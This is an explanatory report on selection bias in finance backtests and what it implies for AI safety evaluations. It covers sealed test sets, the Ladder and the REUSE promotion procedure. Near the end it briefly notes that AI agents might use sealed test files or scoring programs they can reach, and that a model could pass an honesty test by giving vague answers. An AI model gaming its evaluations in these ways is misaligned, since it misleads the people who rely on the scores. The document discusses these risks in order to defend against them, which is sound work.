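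Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, point out that the gap is too short for a precise estimate. The estimate's standard error is about 10 percentage points, so the bias could be anywhere between 0% and 46%. They get a more precise figure from the shrinkage formula described earlier. If the true effects average zero and have a standard deviation of σ standard errors, luck accounts for 1 / (1 + σ²) of a typical result. They find that σ has to be about 3 to explain the many very large *t*-statistics in the literature, which puts luck's share at 10%. Models from three research teams imply 10% to 15%.

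A safety team can't apply that discount unchanged. In the running example with real differences between variants, luck accounts for a third of a typical lead, and the team would need about 900 items instead of 200 to reduce that share to 10%. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) derives a similar pattern for fitted trading models. The share of backtested performance that a model keeps on new data rises toward 100% as its true Sharpe ratio increases.

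### Why researchers disagree about false discoveries

Bailey and López de Prado (2021), in *Finance Is Not Excused*, argue that false discoveries are pervasive in finance. Their main premise is that competition makes profitable strategies very rare, so most strategies that look profitable will be flukes. They cite a study of US exchange-traded funds whose underlying strategies earned about 5% a year above the market before launch and about 0% after. They also cite Hou, Xue and Zhang, who rebuilt 452 published predictors and found that 65% failed to reach a *t* of 1.96 and 82% failed to reach 2.78, a cut-off that allows for multiple testing.

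Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, reach nearly the opposite result, and they show which decisions account for the difference:

| Cumulative change to the analysis | Share of predictors that replicate |
|---|---|
| Hou, Xue and Zhang's result | 35% |
| Longer sample, 15 more predictors, different portfolio construction | 55.6% |
| Leave out predictors that the original studies hadn't found significant | 61.3% |
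| Subtract the return that exposure to the whole market would explain | 82.4% |
| Correct for multiple testing by a standard method | 75.6% |
| Use a Bayesian model in place of that correction | 82.4% |

The definition of replication affects the replication rate far more here than the correction for multiple testing does. The first three changes raise the rate by 47 points, while the standard correction lowers it by 7. The Bayesian model starts by assuming that each predictor's true effect is zero on average, then uses results from similar predictors to help estimate each one. Adjusting the model for publication bias lowers the rate only to 81.5%, or to 79.8% with more cautious assumptions. Both camps have commercial connections, since Kelly and Pedersen have ties to the investment firm AQR and López de Prado works for the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority.

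The camps also disagree about how many ideas are any good. One way to find out is to generate ideas mechanically, so that nobody has to guess how many failures went unpublished. Chen and Zimmermann discuss an experiment that built 18,113 strategies from accounting data. About 30% had a *t*-statistic above 2 or below −2, when luck alone would produce about 5%. At most about one in six of those results (5% out of 30%) can therefore be flukes. *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true* (2022) uses worst-case calculations of this kind to put an upper bound on the share of false findings in the published literature.

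That bound depends on how much weight tiny companies get. The experiment weighted all companies equally. When other researchers generated two million strategies and weighted companies by size, only 10% to 20% had a *t* above 2, so by the same calculation between a quarter and a half of those could be flukes. Hou, Xue and Zhang also gave tiny companies less weight, although Chen and Zimmermann think that study's low replication rate is due more to counting strategies that the original papers had never shown to be significant.

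Researchers have to model the failures missing from the published literature. Harvey and colleagues' model of 316 published factors includes a group with no effect at all, while Chen and Zimmermann's lets effects vary smoothly around zero. The models still give fairly similar estimates for large effects, because journals publish those. Estimates for the ideas that failed are much less certain, and Harvey and colleagues' estimates of how many of the factors tried were real varied widely with their assumptions.

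Part of the dispute is over the word "false". Harvey and colleagues wrote that most claimed findings in financial economics are likely false, yet Chen and Zimmermann calculate that only 6.3% of published factors are false in the baseline version of their model. In that model, a *t* of 2.3 is enough to keep the false discovery rate at 5%. Harvey and colleagues preferred a rate of 1%, which requires a *t* of 3.0, and many published factors fall short of that. But 81% of the factors with a *t* between 1.96 and 3.0 are real in the model, so a result that fails a strict correction is unproven but not necessarily false.

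The optimistic findings may not extend far beyond predictors of individual shares. Chen and Zimmermann say that research on predicting the whole market has a much worse record, and UCLA Anderson Review describes a retest of 46 market predictors in which many didn't hold up. Liu's 2026 results for commercial products are discouraging too. Liu cites a 2022 study in which published strategies lost about 43% of their returns after publication, mostly because of overfitting. That figure conflicts with Chen and Zimmermann's 10% to 15%.

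Both camps can be partly right because they study different populations. Chen and Zimmermann suggest that predictors of individual shares do unusually well because researchers all use the same data and simple, standard methods. Safety research has short tests and few standard methods, so I expect its selected results to shrink more than those of the share predictors.

### Whether the corrections predict later performance

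If the deflated Sharpe ratio and PBO are useful for choosing strategies, they should predict live results better than the raw backtest does. There is little direct evidence on whether they do.

The closest test comes from a company that sells backtesting software. Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin (2026), in *Equity Strategy Backtesting*, combine the deflated Sharpe ratio, PBO and three other checks into one grade. In simulated markets, the grade ranked a strategy with a real advantage above one without it 98.9% of the time, compared with 98.8% for the deflated Sharpe ratio alone. In a preregistered test on real market data, the grade had almost no relationship with later performance (rank correlation 0.013, p = 0.40).

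The corrections may still be useful despite that result, because few of the strategies in the test had any real advantage left, and no grade can usefully rank strategies that are all about equally bad. The test also covers the combined grade, so it provides little evidence about the deflated Sharpe ratio or PBO separately. But the result does show that excellent performance in simulated markets doesn't guarantee success in real ones.

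In *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, Zheng (2026) used simulations to study when such checks are worth using. Each simulation had 40 strategies, five of them truly profitable, and 322 days of data for choosing among them. One rule was to always pick the strategy with the best backtest. The other was to pick the best strategy that passed four checks, including a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 0.95, and to pick nothing if none passed.

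| Typical *t* of a profitable strategy | Wrong picks, best backtest | Simulations in which any strategy passed the checks | Wrong picks among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 59% | 1.7% | 40% |
| 1.44 | 24% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 2.87 | 1% | 60% | 0% |
| 5.74 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A rule that rarely picks anything will make few mistakes in total, so Zheng added a control that accepted the best backtest at random, as rarely as the checks did. At a *t* of 1.44, 20% of the control's picks were wrong, compared with none for the checks, so the checks did contain information. The checks also rejected every strategy in more than 95% of those simulations. The first row, which rests on only a handful of picks, contradicts Zheng's claim that the checks eliminate false discoveries when profits are weak.

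When Zheng first applied the checks to total returns, they rejected every strategy, including real ones with a *t* of 4, because market-wide swings hid the differences between strategies. Subtracting the market's return fixed the problem. A safety team can avoid a similar mistake by comparing each variant with the baseline item by item.

The Quantopian study gives real-world support to the idea behind these corrections, because strategies that had been backtested more often fell further short of their backtest results. But none of these studies shows that choosing strategies by deflated Sharpe ratio or PBO earned investors more than choosing by raw backtest results.

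### Profits that traders compete away

A trading strategy can stop working even if the original result was real. If a journal reports that a kind of share is underpriced, traders buy it, the price rises and the profit shrinks. McLean and Pontiff found signs of this. After publication, trading volume rose in the shares identified by a predictor, and returns fell more for predictors that were cheap to trade on.

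Most safety methods don't become less effective in this way. If one company trains its model to be honest, other companies can use the same method without weakening it. The main exceptions are defences against people who adapt, such as jailbreakers who study a published defence and look for a way around it.

For a safety team, the 26% fall before publication is therefore a better guide than the 58% fall after it. The 73% loss for bank strategies is harder to use because it mixes luck and overfitting with changes in market conditions and competition. Safety teams also face changing conditions, since users may bring a model problems unlike any in the test.

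### Live returns and evidence from deployment

Finance researchers can eventually settle some of these arguments because every live strategy produces a return each day, whether or not anyone expected a problem. But the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of years, so an investor who was promised a ratio of 1.20 and is really getting 0.31 would need about five years of returns for the shortfall to reach two standard errors. Researchers get clearer answers by combining hundreds of strategies.

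A deployed model doesn't produce a record like this. If a trader loses money, the loss appears in the account, but if a model gives a dishonest answer, it may look exactly like an honest one. Counting reported failures can even rank two models in the wrong order:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious failures in a million uses | 100 | 200 |
| Share of failures that anyone notices | 1 in 20 | 1 in 50 |
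| Reported failures | 5 | 4 |

Model B fails twice as often but looks slightly safer because its failures are harder to spot. A team that selected variants with few visible failures could end up with a model like B.

A team could get something closer to a live return by drawing a random sample of real uses and checking every one, whether or not anyone had complained. A few thousand conversations would give a good estimate of how often common problems occur, such as refusals of harmless requests. Serious failures may be too rare to appear in a sample of that size, and reviewers may miss the ones that do. OpenAI's simulation based on its own staff's coding tasks comes closer to this approach than most safety tests, but it still relied on automatic flags.

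Finance researchers could also wait for results. They learned how much to discount a backtest by studying hundreds of products that had already disappointed their buyers. For the most dangerous kinds of AI failure, safety teams have to set their discount before they have a comparable record, because even a few failures could do unacceptable harm.

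## Limiting feedback and keeping fresh tests

A safety team can reduce how much it needs to discount a score by changing how it runs the test. Correcting the score afterwards requires a full count of attempts and rarely works when the team uses earlier scores to design later variants. The score will be less inflated if the team keeps some test items out of the search, or uses very little feedback from those items during it.

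### A final test used once

In the simplest design, the team searches however it likes on its selection set, freezes one variant, and scores it once on items that nobody has used. The number of earlier attempts no longer matters, because the team chose the variant without seeing these items. Even 64 unused items were enough to remove the average bias in Hu and Tang's loops.

A fresh test also requires a lower score for significance. In the running example, a single variant tested on 200 fresh items needs 84.7%, compared with 89.6% for the best of 150 variants on the selection set. A variant with a true pass rate of 85% therefore has a slightly better than even chance of reaching significance on the fresh test, compared with about 3% on the selection set.

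But a final test can't correct a bad choice of variant. If one of the 150 variants has a true score of 85% and the other 149 are at 80%, the better one comes top on the selection set less than one time in five. Otherwise, the team takes one of the 80% variants to the final test and, at best, learns that it is useless.

The main drawback of a fresh test is that its items can be used only once. Suppose a team responds to each failure by building another variant and testing it on the same items. If each useless variant has a 5% chance of passing, there is a better than even chance that at least one of 14 will pass, even if the team learns nothing from its failures. The test also has to be large enough to be useful. With 200 items, the 95% interval around a score of 85% extends about 5 points either way. Narrowing it to 2 points either way takes about 1,200 items.

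### Splitting and replacing items

A team that can't write new items can split the ones it has, choosing a variant on one part and confirming its score on the other. The choice is then noisier because it rests on fewer items. In the version of the running example where the variants' true pass rates have a standard deviation of 4 points, the variant that wins on all 200 items has a true pass rate about 8.7 points above the average variant's. If the team chooses on 100 items and saves the rest, that advantage falls to about 7.6 points, and the confirming score has a standard error of more than 3 points.

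Confirming a shortlist instead of a single variant can help, because the best variant is often near the top without being first. But picking the best of five on the confirming items brings back the winner's curse. If the five are equally good and their errors are independent, the top score on 200 items will be about 3.3 points too high. The team then has to correct for five attempts, which is still much better than correcting for 150.

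Replacing the items regularly avoids both problems, but somebody has to keep writing new ones. The new items may also be harder or easier than the old ones, as Recht and colleagues found with their new ImageNet images, so the team has to score its baseline again on every new batch. If the team instead compares a new variant's score on the new batch with the baseline's score on the old batch, the difference has a standard error of about 4 points on 200-item batches, even if the two batches are equally hard. Scoring both models on the new batch lowers this to about 2.8 points when their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

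A large benchmark can spread the cost over many users. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark with 12,000 practice prompts for developers and 12,000 hidden ones for official grades. The organisers also keep prompts in reserve and rotate them in. At a pass rate of 80%, the standard error on 12,000 independent items is under 0.4 percentage points.

### Why finance researchers distrust held-out data

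Finance researchers know all this and still often reject held-out data. Bailey and colleagues call it the most common protection against overfitting but list five objections to it. Researchers may have already used the held-out data, and even if they haven't, they remember how markets behaved. The held-out period is often too short to give a reliable result. Extending it leaves less data for designing the strategy, and researchers who hold out the latest years must design the strategy without the most relevant data. Finally, the method doesn't account for how many strategies the researcher tried.

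They cite a recommendation against holding out data when an analysis has fewer than 1,000 observations, which is about 20 years of history for a strategy that trades weekly. In *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning*, Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz (2018) likewise describe data availability as a crucial limitation on machine learning in finance.

Many safety tests are too small by the same standard. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), for example, uses JBB-Behaviours, which has 100 items, StrongReject, which has 313, and WildGuardTest, which has 754. Safety teams can at least write more items. The objection about memory applies to safety tests in a different form. A model's training data may include published test items, so a held-out set needs to be private as well as unused.

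The objection about the number of trials doesn't apply if the team tests one frozen variant once on truly new items.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for leaderboards that have to accept submission after submission on the same items. The organiser sets a margin. If a submission beats the best score so far by more than the margin, the entrant sees the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise, the entrant sees the old best score again. With a margin of 5 points, a team might see the following:

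| Submission | Actual score | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 80% |
| Variant 1 | 84% | 80% |
| Variant 2 | 86% | 85% |
| Variant 3 | 89% | 85% |
| Variant 4 | 91% | 90% |

The team never learns that variant 1 did better than the baseline, or that variant 3 did better than variant 2. Those small differences are mostly noise, and an analyst can exploit them. In the earlier true-or-false example, the analyst combined about 70 random answer sheets that had scored slightly above 50%. Under the Ladder, the analyst can identify only the sheets that set a new record. Among 150 random sheets, fewer than six set one on average, even if no margin is required, because each record makes the next one harder to beat. The inflation from combining these few sheets grows no faster than the inflation from picking the best single sheet.

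Blum and Hardt simulated this attack and found that the Ladder's scores stayed within the range that luck would produce. They also replayed the 1,785 real submissions to the photo-quality competition, using a version with an automatically set margin, which requires a submission to beat the best so far by at least one standard error of the item-by-item difference. The top ten places hardly changed, so entrants would have lost little useful ranking information.

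The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. It depends on the number of possible feedback sequences, which is limited because a score can rise by a whole margin only so many times before it reaches 100%. For 150 submissions on 200 items, the guaranteed error is more than 50 points whatever margin the organiser picks, which is too large to be useful. The limit on feedback also fails if people pool what they learn. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives a bound in which the test data required grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant controls. Five teams in the same company that share their results from one sealed test are in much the same position as one entrant with five accounts.

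Other designs also limit feedback. Thresholdout, from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), compares each result on the analyst's own data with the result on the held-out data. If the two are close, the analyst learns nothing further. If they differ, the analyst receives a noisy version of the held-out result, which uses up part of a fixed budget. Thresholdout stops answering when the budget runs out. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a design that returns only yes or no.

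A yes/no answer seems to be enough for a search to make progress. In Bertran and colleagues' study, explorers that received one bit of feedback did as well as those that received full scores. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of feedback in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, using language models that wrote programs to play the Atari game Breakout. A hidden check rejected any new program that was clearly worse than the current one. They measured final performance with a separate test that never affected which programs the check accepted. For all six models, the final program did at least as well when the model received only "accept" or "reject" as when it also received the check's scores. With three runs per model, the differences were no larger than the spread between runs, so they don't show that hiding scores helps.

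### REUSE and the budget for possible histories

Even yes/no answers reveal something about the items, and after enough of them a search can overfit. REUSE, the procedure that Sun and colleagues propose, accounts for this explicitly. In each round:

1. The search proposes one or more candidates. It can use its own development data and the earlier promotion decisions, but it never sees the sealed items or any scores on them.
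2. A program runs each candidate and the current version on the same sealed items. It counts the wins, which only the candidate passes, and the losses, which only the current version passes. It ignores items on which the two agree.
3. If the candidate is no better, each disagreement is at best a coin toss for it. The p-value is therefore the chance of getting at least that many wins by tossing a fair coin once for each disagreement. This is the paired sign test.
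4. The program promotes the candidate if the p-value is below that round's limit. If several candidates pass, it promotes the one with the largest lead.
5. The search learns only which candidate won promotion, if any did.

The limit depends on how many different pasts the search could have had. Suppose there is one candidate per round, and the search has reached round 50 with five promotions. Those five could have fallen among the previous 49 rounds in about 1.9 million ways, and each way might have led to a different fiftieth candidate. But for any one sequence of decisions, the candidate that follows doesn't otherwise depend on the sealed items. Sun and colleagues can therefore treat all 1.9 million comparisons as tests planned in advance, and divide the permitted error among them:

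error budget for one comparison = α / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^(*p*+1)]

- α is the permitted error for the whole search, such as 5%.
- *t* is the round, and *p* is the number of promotions so far.
- C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to place those promotions among the earlier rounds.
- *K* is the number of candidates per round.

The first two factors in the denominator keep the total budget within α however long the search runs. Half of each budget goes to the sign test and half to a lower limit on the size of the gain.

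With 95% probability, every promotion in the search is a real improvement on fresh items of the same kind. This guarantee holds for any search method, even one designed to cheat, provided that the sealed items played no part in development and only the decisions are released. Any single improvement may still be small.

The strictness is partly unavoidable. For a broad class of threshold-based rules, Sun and colleagues construct a search that defeats any threshold that rises much too slowly. The search attaches a random, useless change to each real improvement and records which combinations are promoted. Using only those promotion decisions, it then applies the same majority-vote trick, combining the lucky random changes into one candidate with no real advantage.

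### The live experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on the forest-cover task described earlier, in which a language model proposes changes to a classification program over 200 rounds. They ran each selection rule 30 times with different seeds and used 50,000 separate examples to check whether each promotion was a real improvement.

| Rule | Promotions per run, 2,000 items | False promotions in 30 runs, 2,000 items | True gain, 2,000 items | True gain, 10,000 items |
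|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the round's candidates | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points | 7.19 points |
| Significance test at 5% | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points | 7.23 points |
| Bonferroni correction | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points | 6.90 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points | 7.19 points |

With 2,000 items, REUSE made no false promotions and improved the program as much as the best-of-round rule, which made 75 false promotions. The Bonferroni correction also prevented false promotions but blocked most of the progress. With 10,000 items, it allowed nearly as much progress as REUSE.

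The comparison favours REUSE because it first screened candidates on a development set of 20,000 examples. In a follow-up with 2,000 sealed items, it used those items only about four times per run. The other rules based their promotions on the 2,000 items alone, although the language model saw development scores when it made its proposals. When Sun and colleagues ran a version of REUSE that tested a candidate on the sealed items in every round, it made only 1.0 promotion per run, slightly fewer than Bonferroni. Much of the progress therefore seems to come from having a large development set and rarely testing on the sealed one.

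They also checked what the sealed test contributes. With a development set of only 500 examples and a looser screen, REUSE rejected all nine useless candidates that reached the 10,000 sealed items. A version that promoted every candidate that passed the screen made six false promotions in ten runs. Both versions produced about equally good final programs, so the main benefit of the sealed test was a reliable record of which changes had worked.

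### What 200 items can certify

Sun and colleagues also derive the smallest true gain that REUSE can reliably detect:

minimum detectable gain ≈ √(2*dL* / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of sealed items, *d* is the share of items on which the candidate and the current version disagree, and *L* is the natural logarithm of (2 / error budget). Suppose a safety team has 200 sealed items and proposes one candidate per round, and the two versions disagree on 20% of items. In round 1, the error budget is 5% × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1.25%, so *L* is about 5.1 and the minimum detectable gain is about 10 points. In round 50, after five promotions, the error budget is about one in four trillion, so *L* is about 29.7 and the minimum detectable gain is about 24 points.

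| When the team uses the sealed test | 200 items | 2,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| First time | 10.1 points | 3.2 points | 1.4 points |
| Fourth time, after three promotions | 13.9 points | 4.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 50th time, after no promotions | 15.6 points | 4.9 points | 2.2 points |
| 50th time, after five promotions | 24.4 points | 7.7 points | 3.4 points |

No candidate could meet the 24-point threshold, because two models that disagree on 20% of items can differ by at most 20 points. A candidate also could not pass the exact sign test in round 50. It would need at least 43 wins without a loss, but it could get at most 40.

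The formula is approximate for a test this small, but the exact figures for round 1 are similar. With 40 disagreements, the candidate needs 29 wins against 11 losses, a lead of 9 points. A single test at the usual 5% level needs 26 wins against 14 losses, a lead of 6 points. So even a sealed set of 200 items that the team opens once can't reliably certify a gain of two or three points. To detect a 3-point gain at 20% disagreement, REUSE needs about 2,300 items in round 1 and about 13,000 in round 50 after five promotions.

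When two models disagree on less than 20% of items, the threshold is lower because the comparison is less noisy. But the sign test still requires a minimum number of wins, which in round 1 is eight with no losses, or 4 points on a 200-item test.

Certifying the size of a gain is even harder than certifying that it exists. In the forest-cover experiment, the true gain with 2,000 items averaged 7.0 points, but a direct comparison of the final and starting programs could guarantee only 3.1 points. With 10,000 items, the comparison could guarantee 5.3 of 7.2 points.

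### Separate sets for learning and for certifying

Decision-only feedback keeps researchers from finding out why a variant failed. A rejection might mean that the model lied more often, that it refused harmless requests, or that a formatting error caused the judge to misgrade its answers. Each problem needs a different fix, and researchers usually tell them apart by reading the transcripts. But if they use what they read in the sealed transcripts to design the next variant, the guarantee no longer holds.

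The usual compromise is to keep a development set and a certification set. The team can read every item, reply and verdict in the development set and test on it as often as it likes. The certification set stays sealed, and the team learns only the final decision. In the forest-cover experiment, the development set was ten times larger than the smaller sealed set, so there was plenty of data for the search. A team with only a few hundred items in total would have to leave one set too small to make the other large enough.

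Evaluators still have to check that the sealed test worked properly. ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous capabilities, also separates a development suite from a test suite in its example guidelines for measuring what a model can do. But it asks evaluators to read every test run that fell short of the best score and explain the failure. They may also repair faults such as a crash or a cut-off prompt and run the task again. They should treat a much higher score on the development suite than on the test suite as a possible sign of overfitting. ARC Evals said it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

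Such repairs are fairly safe in a capability test, where underestimating the model is the greater danger. In a test of a safety method, they could inflate the result if evaluators looked for faults only after a failure. The people who hold the sealed set should therefore check both passes and failures, and repair faults in the same way for the baseline and the variant. They can do this without showing the researchers any transcripts. When they retire items, they can release them with all the transcripts, so that researchers eventually learn what went wrong.

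The researchers whose work is being tested should not hold the test set. A separate team in the same company is the cheapest alternative, but it may face pressure to rerun a disappointing test or explain what went wrong. An outside body is more independent. MLCommons, which runs the AILuminate benchmark, is a nonprofit industry association with board members from universities and companies. But employees of Google, Meta and other developers helped build the benchmark, so it still needs strict rules about who can see the hidden prompts.

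If an outside holder sends the sealed prompts to a model on the developer's servers, they may end up in logs that the developer can read. Either the developer has to delete those logs or the holder needs a copy of the model. AI agents pose a more direct danger, because an agent that can reach the sealed files or the scoring program may use them. The holder should keep both on a machine that the agents can't access.

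### Sealed items of the same kind

A sealed test set can confirm improvement only on items like those it contains, however well a team guards it. *Safety Direction Adapter*, for example, used about 60% of each benchmark's prompts to build its method and the other 40% to score it. The two groups shared no prompts but came from the same benchmarks, so by the paper's own account the results measure generalisation within those benchmarks, not transfer to other kinds of prompt.

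REUSE has the same limit. If a model's pass rate rises only because it gives vaguer answers that the judge doesn't count as lies, REUSE will correctly certify the increase, even though the model may be no more honest.

To look for a proxy gap, the team needs a sealed test of a different kind, like the hidden benchmarks and Petri audits that Chen and colleagues used. A team that develops on single factual questions could hold back long conversations, or tasks that require the model to report its own mistakes. It should score the baseline on this test too, and use the test rarely, because adjusting a variant until it does well in the long conversations would turn them into another selection set.
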